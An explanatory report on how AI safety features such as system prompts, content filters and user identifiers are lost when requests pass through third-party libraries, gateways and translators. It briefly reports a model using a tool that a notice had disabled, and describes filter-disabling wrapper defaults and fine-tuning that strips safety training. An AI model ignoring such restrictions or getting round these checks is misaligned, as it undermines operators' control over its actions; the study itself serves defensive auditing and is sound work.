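# Whether safety features are lost when AI capabilities are ported to other software ecosystems

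## What safety features come with an AI model, and where do they operate?

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train large language models, which produce text or code in reply to a request. The public can use these models in the companies' own apps, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Software developers build them into other products through an API (application programming interface), which lets a program send requests to a model and receive replies. The provider is the company that trains the model and offers the official way to use it.

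Providers train AI models to refuse some requests. They also filter inputs and outputs and keep records that help them trace abuse. Some of these protections run on the provider's machines whatever the developer does. Others work only if the developer's program requests them, and many such programs reach the model through third-party code. The quality of the model's answers doesn't show whether these protections are in place.

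### The software between an app and a model

A port is any software or service through which developers reach a model outside the provider's own products and libraries. The simplest kind is a third-party SDK (software development kit), a library that lets programs in one language call the model's API. Providers maintain official SDKs for some languages and leave others to volunteers. OpenAI links to community libraries for languages including Kotlin, PHP, Rust and Swift, but warns that it does not verify their correctness or security. A wrapper does more than an SDK, calling the model on the developer's behalf and choosing some of the settings.

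Other ports exist because every provider has its own request format. A translator converts a request from one format to another, so a program written for Claude can run on Gemini. Liu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Testing Conversation Preservation Across LLM APIs*, distinguish four places where translation happens: a library inside the calling program, a proxy on the developer's own machine, a shared gateway, and an endpoint run by the provider. A gateway is a server between applications and several providers that routes requests and often translates them. A compatibility layer is an endpoint that accepts another company's format, usually OpenAI's.

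In two other kinds of port, users deal with another party instead of the provider. An API clone is that party's imitation of the provider's API, often running a different model. Modular, which publishes a handbook on running AI models, describes servers that accept requests in Anthropic's format for open-source models. The common request fields usually work on these servers, but support for other fields is inconsistent. A shadow API is a reseller that sells access to a named model without documenting how it reaches that model.

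### One request, there and back

Suppose a small company makes a homework app. When a student types a question, the app calls a model through a community library. The library sends the request to a gateway, which can route it to any of several providers.

If the student had typed it into ChatGPT, safeguards that exist only in the provider's own app would have applied. OpenAI predicts users' ages there and gives them a safer version when it is unsure. Parents can set quiet hours and are notified if the system detects signs of acute distress. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI began a global rollout of a dedicated version for users aged 13 to 17. Its age prediction and automated protections still have limits, according to TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards — but Safety Gaps Remain* (2026). The homework app calls the model through the API instead of ChatGPT, so its developer has to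 build any equivalent safeguards. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* advises developers to make users log in, limit the length of their input and, wherever possible, have a person review outputs before anyone relies on them. The API does not supply the log-in page or the reviewer.

The app now assembles its request, probably starting with a system prompt. These instructions come before the conversation and carry more authority than the user's messages. Here they might tell the model that it is tutoring schoolchildren. Providers also write system prompts for their own apps. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, Claude's web, desktop and mobile apps begin every conversation with one, which among other things encourages Claude to discuss topics factually and objectively. Anthropic's updates to that prompt do not apply to the Claude API.

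The developer may also have the student's question checked by a moderation endpoint, a separate service that classifies text or images as harmful. OpenAI offers one for free. It returns an overall flag and a score for each category of harm, and a developer can also request those scores in the same call that generates the answer. Even then the model "still generates normally", so the developer's code must read the flag and decide whether to withhold anything. If the app streams the reply, showing the words as the model produces them, the student will have seen the whole reply before the scores arrive.

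A developer can send two more fields with the question. One is a safety setting, which controls how strictly the provider filters content. Google's *Safety settings* describes this field for the Gemini API, where developers can choose a level for each category of harm. The other is an end-user identifier, which tells the provider which of the developer's users sent the request. OpenAI's version, `safety_identifier`, is typically a scrambled username or email address, so that OpenAI can recognise a returning user without learning who they are. OpenAI recommends this field but does not require it.

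The library turns all this into a web request. It can send only the fields its author included, unless it lets developers add others. The gateway then picks a provider and translates the request if necessary. The field holding the student's identifier may need to be renamed, since Anthropic calls it `metadata.user_id`. Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* describes a gateway that renames the field and sends the same value if the request falls back to another provider. LiteLLM, a widely used translation library, also converts the field from Anthropic's format to OpenAI's. According to LiteLLM's *v1/messages → /responses Parameter Mapping*, it truncates the value to 64 characters on one route but not on another, so a long identifier can reach OpenAI in two different forms.

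Providers run some filters on their own servers that callers cannot turn off. Google's *Understand and configure safety settings* lists dangerous weapons, cyberattacks and the exploitation of children among the harms that Google always screens for. This screening covers every prompt and response, whatever level the developer chooses for the adjustable filters. OpenAI checks a customer's conduct over time as well as single requests. Since introducing GPT-5, it has classified requests to that model by risk. An organisation that repeatedly sends high-risk requests gets an error and a warning email, and if the requests continue, usually for more than seven days, OpenAI stops its access. OpenAI may also delay the start of a streamed reply while it runs further checks, and if a check fails, no text appears.

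OpenAI can use the identifier to block a single user. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* explains that without one, suspicious traffic can make the whole organisation temporarily lose access to the affected models. For the homework app, one student's misuse could shut out every other student.

Finally, any tendency the model itself has to refuse dangerous requests lies in its weights, the numbers adjusted during training. Google relies on this tendency heavily enough to leave the adjustable filters off by default on Gemini 2.5 and later models, citing "the model's inherent safety".

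The reply then passes back through the same steps, and the port has to convert warnings as well as text. If a Gemini filter blocks the content, the caller gets an error with a code for the reason, which the app has to handle. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* describes a compatibility layer for Claude in which the field that OpenAI's format reserves for refusals is always empty, so an app that checks only that field will never detect a refusal.

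### Who enforces a feature, and what happens if nobody acts

Two questions sort these protections: who enforces the feature, and does it work if the developer does nothing?

| Feature | Current example | Who enforces it | Does it work if the developer does nothing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training in the weights | Gemini's "inherent safety" | The model | Yes, wherever the same weights answer |
| Always-on filter | Gemini's block on content that endangers children | The provider's servers | Yes |
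| Adjustable safety setting | Gemini's `safety_settings` | The provider's servers, at the level in the request | No, on Gemini 2.5 and later |
| Moderation endpoint | OpenAI's `omni-moderation-latest` | The developer's code | No |
| System prompt | The prompt in Claude's apps | The model, on instructions from whoever builds the app | Only in the provider's app |
| End-user identifier | OpenAI's `safety_identifier` | The provider, with data from the developer | No |
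| App-only safeguard | ChatGPT for Teens | The provider's app | Only in the provider's app |

The form a safety feature takes, and where it operates, can differ between providers. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of controls that operate while a model is in use, compares how four companies filter outputs. Amazon's Bedrock service sells a configurable filtering layer, Anthropic enforces its usage policy on its own servers, OpenAI offers a classifier for developers to call, and Google lets developers set thresholds in the request. A developer who relied on a strict Gemini setting and moves to an OpenAI model has to start calling a classifier to keep a comparable filter. Software that translates requests from one format to the other can work correctly and the app will still lose its filter, because converting the format does not add the extra call.

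Features that the provider enforces on its own servers, without the caller's help, should survive any port that still delivers requests to those servers, because a library or gateway cannot turn them off. Features that depend on action by the developer's code are at risk, and the risk should grow with each piece of software that has to pass a field along. Adjustable settings and end-user identifiers combine the two, because the provider enforces them but relies on a field that may never arrive.

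A port can accidentally disrupt a server-side safety feature by changing a setting that seems unrelated to safety. Anthropic warns that, depending on the model, text may lack its watermark (a hidden statistical mark in the wording) if the request changes `temperature` or `top_p`, two controls on how varied the output is. A wrapper that sets its own temperature to make the prose livelier could therefore remove the watermark. A host can also add protection. Google's cloud service runs its own classifier for suspected child abuse material on images sent to the Anthropic models it hosts, separately from Anthropic's filtering. Ansari concludes that the provider's published safeguards do not fully describe what governs a model on someone else's platform.

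### Five ways a feature can fail to arrive

A feature can be *dropped in translation*, meaning that the developer sends it but the software leaves it out. Anthropic's compatibility layer silently ignores OpenAI's `user` and `metadata` fields, although Anthropic's own API accepts an end-user identifier. Liu and colleagues replayed requests they had captured from coding agents and found that translators stripped out system prompts and safety filters. On recent Gemini models, losing a filter setting leaves the filter off, because that is the default.

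A safety filter can be *switched off by a wrapper's default*. This happens when the developer doesn't choose a filter setting and the wrapper supplies a permissive one. Google recommends that developers who run their own moderation turn off automatic blocking. If a general-purpose library copies that choice, it also affects developers who have no moderation. To find the problem, an auditor has to read the wrapper's code or capture what it sends. Comparing the request before and after translation would not reveal it, because the wrapper adds the permissive value before translation.

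Sometimes developers can't use a safety feature because the port has no field for it. Vercel's gateway forwards safety identifiers for text generation, but its interface for embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text, e.g. for search) has no `safety_identifier` field. Developers can use the older `user` field there, but the gateway sends it only to OpenAI's embedding models, so they cannot pass an identifier to any other embedding model through that interface.

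A feature may also be *available but never called*, as when a library supports and documents moderation but the app does not use it. This also happens with official SDKs, so an app's lack of moderation is weak evidence that a port is at fault. The port is partly responsible if it makes the call harder to find or write than the official library does.

Finally, a feature can be *absent because another model answers*. Liu and colleagues surveyed five gateways and found that one, Bifrost, by default sends failed requests for Anthropic models to a fallback that uses OpenAI's format. The gateway returns the answer in Anthropic's format, and only the response headers show that the provider has changed. Claude's training and Anthropic's filters then don't affect the answer, though the substitute may have its own protections. API clones also substitute another model, but they do so openly, at least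 where the operator names the model. With a shadow API, the buyer may have to test the model's behaviour to find out which model is answering.

### Deliberate removal

The app's developer did not knowingly remove a protection in any of these five cases. Deliberate removal can be legitimate, as in Google's example of a developer who writes video game dialogue and allows more content that the filter rates as dangerous. It can also be an attack. Ansari cites experiments by Qi and colleagues, who showed that fine-tuning (further training on new examples) can disable a model's safety training.

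Which safety features an attacker can remove depends on what they control. Fine-tuning changes a model's weights and therefore its tendency to refuse requests. Ansari argues that a separate moderation classifier, a limit on each account's use or the power to suspend an account can still work after fine-tuning, unless the attacker also runs the platform. Someone who downloads a model's weights and runs them on a private computer controls both the weights and the platform.

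Wrapper defaults are hard to classify because the wrapper's author may have turned the filter off on purpose without the developers who use the wrapper knowing. The classification depends on what the developer knows. A developer who picks a wrapper because it advertises unfiltered output has removed the filter deliberately, while one who installs it to save typing and never learns of the setting has lost the filter through a default setting.

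## What is lost when software translates a request from one provider's format to another's?

Translation software usually preserves the words of a conversation but is less reliable with the information attached to them, such as who gave an instruction, whether a tool failed, or which end user is asking. In an audit published in November 2026, Liu and colleagues tested six configurations of five translation libraries. Of 685 completed translations, 127 (18.5%) silently changed the prompt, a message's role or the information about tools, even though the target API could have represented what was lost. Most of these changes affected the conversation rather than a safety feature, but the study also found a gateway that switched off Gemini's content filters without logging it, and several translators that dropped the identifier providers use to trace abuse.

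### How the checker compares two requests

Providers' formats differ even where the meaning is the same, so comparing a request line by line with its translation doesn't work. Anthropic puts the system prompt in its own field, while OpenAI's Chat Completions format makes it the first message. Gemini calls the assistant "model". Liu and colleagues therefore wrote a program, isloss, that converts both requests into a common representation and compares the results. The representation lists the events of the conversation in order, with each event's speaker, content type, content, and flags such as an error mark. It also records the settings the caller chose, such as a limit on reply length.

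Next, 27 rules sort the differences. Eight describe harmless changes, such as renaming a role or merging two adjacent messages from the same speaker. Thirteen catch changes to protected information, such as a deleted message or a broken link between a tool call and its result. The other six cover cases the study reports separately, including losses that a translator documents because the target format has no suitable field. The program doesn't call an AI model or need a correct translation to compare against.

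To capture the translations, the researchers ran each library through its documented interface, pointed it at a local server standing in for the provider, and recorded what it sent. If a library rejected a request with an error, they counted that as failing closed and left it out of the comparison.

A change is silent if the translator doesn't warn the caller, and avoidable if the target API documents a field that could have held the information. For example, a translator can lose the mark that shows a tool has failed. A tool is a function that the calling program runs at the model's request, such as a web search or a shell command. When a tool fails, a program using Anthropic's format marks the result with `is_error: true`. Gemini's format also documents a convention for errors, so a translator that omits the mark when sending the result to Gemini causes an avoidable loss. Chat Completions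 has no field for tool errors, so the translator can't keep the mark in its original form, though it could still warn the caller or reject the request.

Version 7 of Vercel's AI SDK, one of the libraries tested, dropped the failure mark when translating requests for Gemini. In scenarios where the right response depended on noticing the failure, two Gemini models responded correctly in 30 of 30 trials with the mark and in 0 of 30 without it.

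### From 685 translations to 127

A generator produced the test requests by combining 14 features of an Anthropic-format request so that every possible combination of any four features appeared at least once. This produced 357 distinct templates, of which 51 satisfied Anthropic's documented rules. The researchers sent each of the 51 along 14 routes, each pairing one library configuration with one target format. The target formats were OpenAI's, Gemini's, and Anthropic's own, which was included because some libraries rewrite a request even when the source and target formats are the same. Of the resulting 714 attempts, the libraries rejected 29 and completed 685.

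| Translations remaining at each step | Number | Share of 685 |
|---|---|---|
| Completed | 685 | 100% |
| Differ from the source in a way that might matter | 489 | 71.4% |
| Still differ after known harmless changes are set aside | 485 | 70.8% |
| Contain an unannounced change to protected information | 467 | 68.2% |
| Also satisfy the target API's documented format | 333 | 48.6% |
| Contain a silent, avoidable change to prompt, role or tool information | 127 | 18.5% |

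The drop from 467 to 333 removes requests that break the target's documented rules. A provider would probably reject many of these, so the developer would learn that something was wrong. The last step removes another 206. In some, the target had nowhere to put the information, and in others the change affected something outside the prompt, roles and tools, such as a sampling setting or a user identifier. The most common change, found in 261 translations, was the loss of redacted reasoning blocks, which most targets cannot store. Anthropic's API returns these blocks in unreadable form for the caller to send back later.

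The 18.5% figure is a strict count, but it depends on some judgement about what to include. Other rules for deciding which requests are valid gave rates between 12.9% and 19.6%, and other ways of counting gave 16.5% to 25.7%. The default count excludes one change that matters for safety, the demotion of a system instruction to an ordinary user message, even where the target could have kept the instruction's rank. Including these demotions raises the total only from 127 to 134, but this suite had no system messages in the middle of a conversation, where demotion did the most damage in a separate test.

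The 127 losses were spread unevenly across libraries. @musistudio/llms, the translation engine in the 1.x releases of a program called claude-code-router, had 44 in 153 translations. Versions 5 and 7 of Vercel's AI SDK had 39 each, also in 153 translations, and claude-code-proxy had 5 in 22. LLM-Rosetta and LiteLLM had none, but LiteLLM's zero is misleading. It altered protected information in 37 of its 51 translations. These weren't counted because, at the point where the researchers captured them, all 37 still contained a field that the target format doesn't allow, so they failed the validity check. When the researchers instead captured the final web request on one of LiteLLM's routes, the library had removed that field, and the overall total rose to 132.

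Most of the losses look like oversights. Liu and colleagues traced the changes to the libraries' source code and identified 54 candidate defects, 41 of them omissions and 13 explicit rewrites. The libraries' own tests offer little protection. The researchers examined 462 test files from 11 translation projects and found none that systematically compared a translated request with its source. For 26 of the 41 kinds of change they checked in the four best-tested projects, existing tests treated the altered output as correct, so a maintainer who restored the missing information would make those tests fail.

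These rates describe requests built to exercise unusual combinations of features. In a live test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted only 13 of the 51 templates. The rate among those 13 was almost the same (34 of 182 translations, or 18.7%), so the main result does not depend on requests that a real endpoint would refuse. Ordinary requests seem to be altered less often. The researchers recorded 36 requests from six command-line coding agents, programs in which a model edits files and runs commands. These contained 14 distinct templates in Anthropic's format, seven of which passed the validity check. Replayed along the 14 routes, those seven produced 4 silent, avoidable changes to prompt, role or tool information in 98 translations (4.1%). Counting every avoidable change raises the figure to 23 of 98. Seven templates are too few to estimate a rate for coding agents in general, but they suggest that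 18.5% is too high for everyday use.

### How often the checker is wrong

To measure the checker's accuracy, Liu and colleagues had AI agents write pairs of requests from the providers' documentation, without access to the checker's code. Some pairs contained a planted fault and others only a permitted change of form. The checker found 95 of 125 planted faults (76.0%) and wrongly flagged 2 of 100 permitted changes. A loss it reports is therefore usually real, but the absence of a report is weaker evidence that nothing was lost. Gemini 3.8 Flash, asked to judge the same pairs, found more faults (103) but also flagged 12 permitted changes.

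Human reviewers were less certain about what counts as a defect. Working in pairs, they agreed that 31 of the 54 candidates were defects and that 11 were acceptable, and they disagreed about the other 12. Their judgements were much clearer for avoidable losses, where they confirmed 23 of 28 candidates as defects and accepted only one. When the target format had no field for the information, they called the loss a defect in only 6 of the 16 cases on which they agreed. This is a good reason to base the headline figure on avoidable losses, but doing so leaves out harm that users might still suffer when an app depends on information the target format can't hold.

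### An instruction that disables a tool

The clearest example of a lost control is the system message sent partway through a conversation. Anthropic introduced these messages with Claude Opus 4.8 on 28 May 2026. Previously, to add a rule with system-level authority, a developer had to edit the system prompt at the start of the request. According to Anthropic's *Mid-conversation system messages and tool changes* (2026), Claude treats the new messages, like the system prompt, as coming from the application's operator, so they outrank the user's messages. Suggested uses include telling the model that the available tools have changed.

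Liu and colleagues tested such a case. An agent uses a tool called `run_cmd` to list the files in a folder and finds two, `a.txt` and `b.txt`. The program that runs the agent then inserts a system message saying that `run_cmd` is disabled and that the model should refuse any further shell use. The user asks the agent to delete `b.txt`. A model that receives and obeys the message will refuse. The researchers wrote 11 versions of the message and made two requests with each, placing it either before the assistant's next reply or at the very end, after the user's request. They translated all 22 requests into OpenAI's Chat Completions format.

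Each library treated all 22 in the same way:

| What happened to the instruction | Library |
|---|---|
| Kept, with its role and position | Vercel AI SDK v5, LLM-Rosetta |
| Request rejected with an error | Vercel AI SDK v7, claude-code-proxy |
| Demoted to a user message, with an added note | LiteLLM |
| Deleted | @musistudio/llms |

Neither LiteLLM nor @musistudio/llms gave a warning. OpenAI's format accepts a system message in both positions, so the libraries could have kept it.

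The researchers next sent the intact and altered requests to live models. With the instruction in place, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite refused to use the disabled tool in 11 of 11 trials. After deletion it refused in 0 of 11, and the result was the same for both positions. Refusals also disappeared on Gemini 3.8 Flash and on Qwen2.5, an open-weight model. These trials ran at temperature zero, the setting that varies a model's output least. In separate Qwen2.5 trials with more varied output, refusals fell from 50 of 60 to 13 of 60, so a model may sometimes refuse even without the instruction.

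Demotion did less harm, and the models still refused in five of the six combinations of model and position. Gemini 3.8 Flash stopped refusing when the demoted message came last. The test was fairly gentle, because the user asked for a deletion but never disputed the ban. If the user had told the model to ignore the ban, the demoted instruction would not have outranked that request.

A related experiment on Claude partly supports this. The researchers put the notice in the user's message and compared the models' behaviour with and without it. Claude Haiku 5.5 refused in 30 of 30 trials with the notice and in none without it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused in 10 of 30 trials with the notice and in none without it, a smaller difference than the researchers had predicted. In 9 of the 20 trials where Sonnet saw the notice but did not refuse, it used the tool and said that an instruction in the chat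 could not disable a tool.

LiteLLM's *bedrock invoke prompt caching incident* reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, wrote a new mid-conversation system message about every three turns. Some models don't support these messages, and AWS's *Mid-conversation system messages* explains that Amazon's Bedrock service returns an error when a request sends one to such a model. One of LiteLLM's customers avoided the errors by moving every system message to the top of the request, and LiteLLM released that fix to everyone on 4 July 2026. The instructions kept their system-level authority, but each new one now changed the beginning of the request, so Bedrock could no longer reuse its stored processing of the earlier conversation, and customers' costs rose.

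When LiteLLM translates requests for OpenAI's Chat Completions interface, it converts mid-conversation system messages to user messages. Liu and colleagues cite a September 2026 code change that does this deliberately, and LiteLLM's tests check for that result. OpenAI also offers a newer interface called Responses, and the researchers compared the two on 236 templates with a mid-conversation system message. LiteLLM kept the message's role and position in all 236 requests to Responses and in none of those to Chat Completions. An instruction could therefore lose its authority when a developer changes which OpenAI interface the library uses, even if the library and the model stay the same.

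Other kinds of lost information also affected behaviour. The researchers traced the 54 candidate defects to 18 underlying mechanisms and tested ten of these on live models, where nine changed at least one measured outcome. When a translator weakened a requirement that the model use a tool, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite used one in 3 of 30 trials instead of all 30. When another library raised the reply limit from 100 tokens to 1,124 (a token is a word or part of a word), both Claude models exceeded the original limit every time. But translation caused no detectable fall in accuracy on 100 school mathematics problems. Those problems don't depend on tools or on instructions given midway, so a developer who checked a new translator with a standard test like this could easily conclude that nothing was missing.

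### System prompts, content filters and user identifiers

The 18.5% figure is weak evidence about several safety features developers send with a request. The main suite started from Anthropic-format requests, which don't carry Gemini's adjustable filter settings. It did include end-user identifiers, but the strict count excludes them because they are metadata. The evidence on these features comes from other parts of the study.

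Identifiers disappeared often. In the main suite, libraries dropped Anthropic's `metadata.user_id` in 92 of the 685 translations. These came from six combinations of library and target format, and in four of the six the target had a field for the value. Liu and colleagues also compared OpenAI's two interfaces on a larger set of requests, of which 115 carried an identifier:

| Translator | Identifiers kept, Chat Completions | Identifiers kept, Responses |
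|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM | 0 of 115 | 115 of 115 |
| Bifrost | 0 of 115 | 115 of 115 |
| LLM-Rosetta | 0 of 115 | 0 of 115 |
| CLIProxyAPI | 0 of 115 | 0 of 115 |
| Vercel AI SDK | 0 of 38 (affected by the test program) | 0 of 38 (affected by the test program) |

In this comparison, the researchers' test program passed the identifier to Vercel's AI SDK only when the target was Anthropic, so the library could not have sent it to OpenAI, and its figures are not evidence against it. The other four did lose every identifier when they translated requests for Chat Completions. LiteLLM and Bifrost moved the value into OpenAI's `user` field when they sent the same requests to Responses, so the loss with Chat Completions came from how the software was written.

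In LiteLLM, whether identifiers are sent can depend on an unrelated setting. LiteLLM normally sends Anthropic-format requests for OpenAI models through Responses, but it uses Chat Completions if the request includes `stop_sequences`, a list of strings at which the model should stop writing. If the library behaves as it did in the comparison, a developer who adds a stop sequence will no longer send identifiers. The app would still work, so the developer might not find out until OpenAI restricted the whole organisation over one user's requests.

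CLIProxyAPI, a gateway that developers run on their own machines, removed safety features most directly. Liu and colleagues replayed requests recorded from gemini-cli, Google's command-line coding agent, and found that CLIProxyAPI removed the agent's system prompt in 4 of 4 cases. It also disabled Gemini's safety filters and wrote nothing to its log. Any rules in that prompt about the agent's conduct would not have reached the model. Liu and colleagues reported their safety-sensitive findings privately, and by 15 October 2026 no fix had come through that channel.

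Four requests are a small sample, and CLIProxyAPI does not strip system prompts on every route. In the comparison of OpenAI's interfaces, it preserved the opening system prompt in all 239 Anthropic-format requests that had one, on both routes. LiteLLM and LLM-Rosetta did the same. A developer can't assume that a gateway that handles one route correctly will do so on another.

The documentation for an older version of CLIProxyAPI may explain why the filters were off. In pkg.go.dev's *common* (2025), it describes a function that adds default Gemini safety settings to a request that has none. If the version in the study worked similarly, the gateway was adding its own permissive default rather than losing a setting in translation. A default of "off" changes nothing on recent Gemini models, where Google already leaves the adjustable filters off. However, a gateway that overrode a developer's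 stricter setting would remove protection. Google's always-on blocks would remain in either case. The study did not measure whether the models returned more harmful text.

### Gateways, replies and Google's own compatibility layer

Bifrost and new-api, two gateways that developers can host themselves, changed protected information in 187 of 204 translations (91.7%), a higher rate than the libraries' 467 of 685 (68.2%) before the stricter filters were applied. Only 103 of the 187 altered translations passed the check on the target's format. Portkey's gateway rejected every Anthropic-format request that the researchers tried to send to OpenAI or Gemini. This avoids silent loss but leaves the developer without a working translation.

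Apps can also pass a request through two translators in a row, as when a library sends it to a gateway. Liu and colleagues chained pairs of libraries together and assessed 689 of the resulting translations. They judged that 287 (41.7%) contained a change that arose only from the two-step route, which testing each library separately would not have exposed.

Information can also be lost when the reply is translated back. Seven translators changed the meaning of 391 of 1,115 replies (35.1%), and 278 of these changes were avoidable. In another test, 203 of 558 streamed replies either crashed at least one of OpenAI's official SDKs or left it with a corrupted message. It is harder to say how many refusals are lost this way, because the checker did not read the field in which OpenAI streams a refusal. The researchers found this gap in three of the streams they examined.

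The researchers inspected only software they could run themselves, which excluded commercial gateways hosted on vendors' servers and the compatibility layers operated by OpenAI and Anthropic. They also sent no requests to GPT models, so the behavioural results for translations into OpenAI's format come from other models. A hosted service may translate better or worse than the open-source gateways, and its customers cannot directly see the request it sends.

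The researchers tested one hosted service, Google's endpoint for requests in OpenAI's format. Since they couldn't capture the translated request, they wrote conversations in which the model's answer would show whether a particular piece of information had arrived, and compared the answers with those from Gemini's own API. They ran each test ten times. The endpoint passed 10 of the 11 tests. It did much better than most of the open-source software, but on a different and far smaller set of tests.

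In the failed probe, the request opened with two system messages, and only the second had any effect. Some apps split their instructions this way, with one message for general rules and another for the task. If the safety rules came first, Gemini would answer without them, and the developer would receive an ordinary reply.

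## Do wrappers switch off adjustable content filters?

Some wrappers switch off adjustable content filters. One-api, a popular gateway, sets the filters on Google's Gemini API to block nothing unless the operator changes the setting. Its successor, new-api, and several smaller projects do much the same. Other wrappers leave the setting out, so Google's default applies. Until September 2024 that default blocked anything rated medium or above, so a permissive wrapper removed a working filter. Google has since turned the filters off by default on its newer models. On those models, a permissive wrapper matters mainly when someone had asked for a filter.

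### What the filters block

Gemini's adjustable filters are classifiers that rate the prompt and the reply as negligible, low, medium or high for each category of harm. They block anything rated at or above the threshold set in the request. In October 2026, Google listed five categories for the Gemini API: harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit content, dangerous content, and jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around the filters).

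| Threshold | What the filter blocks |
|---|---|
| `BLOCK_LOW_AND_ABOVE` | Content rated low, medium or high |
| `BLOCK_MEDIUM_AND_ABOVE` | Content rated medium or high |
| `BLOCK_ONLY_HIGH` | Content rated high |
| `BLOCK_NONE` | Nothing, but Google still returns the ratings |
| `OFF` | Nothing, and Google returns no ratings |

The difference between the last two matters for ports. Developers who run their own moderation can use the ratings, so Google's documentation for Firebase, a toolkit for building mobile and web apps, points them to `BLOCK_NONE`. If a wrapper sends `BLOCK_NONE` and then discards the ratings, the app has neither Google's filter nor the ratings to build its own.

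The Gemini API rates content by how likely it is to be harmful, not by how severe the harm would be. In Google's example, "The robot punched me" might get a higher rating than "The robot slashed me up", although the second sentence describes worse violence. Google's cloud platform, which also sells access to Gemini, adds a severity score and by default uses both scores, according to Google's *Safety and content filters*. The same text could therefore pass on one service and fail on the other, even with the same threshold.

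Google's always-on filters apply at every threshold, including `OFF`. On the cloud platform and in Firebase, they also block replies that would expose sensitive personal data, such as national identity numbers.

### How Google's default went from medium to off

A request without a safety setting gets Google's default, which has changed several times.

| Period | Default when the request has no safety setting |
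|---|---|
| PaLM API, before Gemini | Blocks medium and above for sexual, violent, dangerous and medical content, and low and above for derogatory and toxic content |
| July 2024 | Blocks medium and above in all four categories |
| From 24 September 2024 | No filter on two updated Gemini 1.5 models; older models unchanged |
| 2025 | Blocks nothing on newer stable models, and medium and above on most others |
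| October 2026 | Off for Gemini 2.5 and later |

In the PaLM API, which gave developers access to an earlier family of language models, Google filtered medical content as a separate category. By July 2024 that category was gone, and Google described the medium threshold as a suitable baseline for most uses of Gemini.

Kilpatrick and Basu Mallick (2024), in *Updated production-ready Gemini models, reduced 1.5 Pro pricing, increased rate limits*, announced that Google would still offer the filters for Gemini-1.5-Pro-002 and Gemini-1.5-Flash-002 but would no longer apply them by default, so that developers could choose a configuration for their own use. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, welcomed the change. Because it applied only to these models and not to the whole API, for a time two otherwise identical requests with no safety setting were filtered differently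 if one named an -001 model and the other an -002 model.

Google didn't update its documentation consistently when the default changed. In 2025 it stated on a single page both that the filters blocked medium and above by default and that newer stable models blocked nothing. The cloud documentation still has a similar conflict, listing `OFF` as the default from Gemini 2.5 Flash onwards but `BLOCK_MEDIUM_AND_ABOVE` as the default in its instructions for direct web requests.

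Firebase's documentation differs between Google's Chinese and English sites. On the Chinese site, *Understand and use safety settings* still gave medium as the default in October 2026. Google had published the same sentence in English in May 2025, but the current English page gives no default. Suppose the developer of the homework app reads the Chinese site, decides that medium is strict enough for schoolchildren, and leaves the setting out. Every Gemini model that Firebase now supports is version 2.5 or later, so the app would run with no adjustable filter, even though the developer used only Google's software and instructions.

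### What wrappers send when the user chooses nothing

One-api is a gateway that accepts requests in OpenAI's format and passes them to Gemini, Claude and many other models. OpenAI's format has no field for Gemini's safety thresholds, so the gateway must either set them or leave them out. One-api's documentation lists a variable, `GEMINI_SAFETY_SETTING`, that defaults to `BLOCK_NONE`. The gateway's operator can change this variable, but a developer who only sends requests through the gateway can't, and may not know it exists.

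Many developers could be in that position. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, recorded 25,015 stars for one-api in May 2025, and SourcePulse's *one-api by songquanpeng* listed 31,758 in 2026. Stars are users' bookmarks on the code-hosting site GitHub and a rough sign of interest. The newest code that Ecosyste.ms found dated from 21 February 2025, so people were still discovering one-api after its development had slowed. Stars don't show how many copies are running or how many users each copy serves. One-api lets an operator redistribute access to other people, which suits resellers.

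New-api, which grew out of one-api, sends `OFF`. Its settings file has one entry for Gemini's filters, which the code applies to every category the operator has not set a threshold for. SourcePulse's *new-api by QuantumNous* listed 10,639 stars for the project in January 2026. A third gateway, Veloera, has a settings file, *gemini.go*, with the same structure. Veloera sends `BLOCK_NONE` for the categories named in that file and `OFF` for any others.

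| Project | Type of software | Gemini filter when the user chooses nothing |
|---|---|---|
| one-api | Gateway | `BLOCK_NONE` |
| new-api | Gateway | `OFF` |
| Veloera | Gateway | `BLOCK_NONE` for named categories, otherwise `OFF` |
| GeminiProChat | Web chat client | `BLOCK_NONE` |
| pyVideoTrans | Video translation program | `BLOCK_NONE` |
| Drupal's Gemini module | Website plug-in | Google's default |
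| Msty | Desktop chat client | Google's default |

CLIProxyAPI, the gateway that switched off the filters in requests from Google's own coding agent, is one of the permissive projects. The table can't show what share of all wrappers disable the filters, because projects are easier to find when their maintainers or users have discussed the setting.

The last two projects lose the filter in another way. The Gemini module for Drupal, a system for building websites, passed no safety thresholds to Google when jibla, in *Add safety settings support*, proposed letting site owners choose them. Msty's interface has no control for the filters, though users can add the parameter by hand. Msty's *Set Safety Settings When Using Gemini Models* says that Google's default aims to balance openness and safety, which describes the default of early 2024 better than the current one.

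Some chat clients let people adjust the filters. TypingMind's *safety settings for gemini models* describes controls in the advanced model settings. LibreChat lets an administrator choose a threshold for each category, and its documentation, in *ai providers*, uses `BLOCK_ONLY_HIGH` as the example value. Copying that example in July 2024 would have loosened Google's default filter, but copying it today turns on a filter that Google leaves off by default.

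### When an override removes protection

The effect of an override depends on what Google does when the field is missing and on whether the developer had asked for a filter. The table below compares a wrapper that forwards the developer's setting unchanged with one that always sends `BLOCK_NONE`.

| Google's default | What the wrapper does | Developer sets nothing | Developer asks for the strictest filter |
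|---|---|---|---|
| On, at medium | Forwards the setting | Medium filter applies | Strictest filter applies |
| On, at medium | Sends `BLOCK_NONE` | Medium filter is lost | Strictest filter is lost |
| Off | Forwards the setting | No filter | Strictest filter applies |
| Off | Sends `BLOCK_NONE` | No filter, as without the wrapper | Strictest filter is lost |

In July 2024, an app that reached Gemini 1.5 through a gateway sending `BLOCK_NONE` lost protection in all four categories, even if its developer had never thought about filters. The same setting removes no protection when the app calls Gemini 3.8 Flash, because Google would block nothing even without it. The setting could help slightly if the gateway passes on the ratings that Google returns with `BLOCK_NONE` and would otherwise omit.

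A developer who wants a strict filter loses it under either default. This matters for a product like the homework app, whose developer might set every category to `BLOCK_LOW_AND_ABOVE`, test the app with ordinary homework questions, and see no difference between a wrapper that forwards the setting and one that replaces it.

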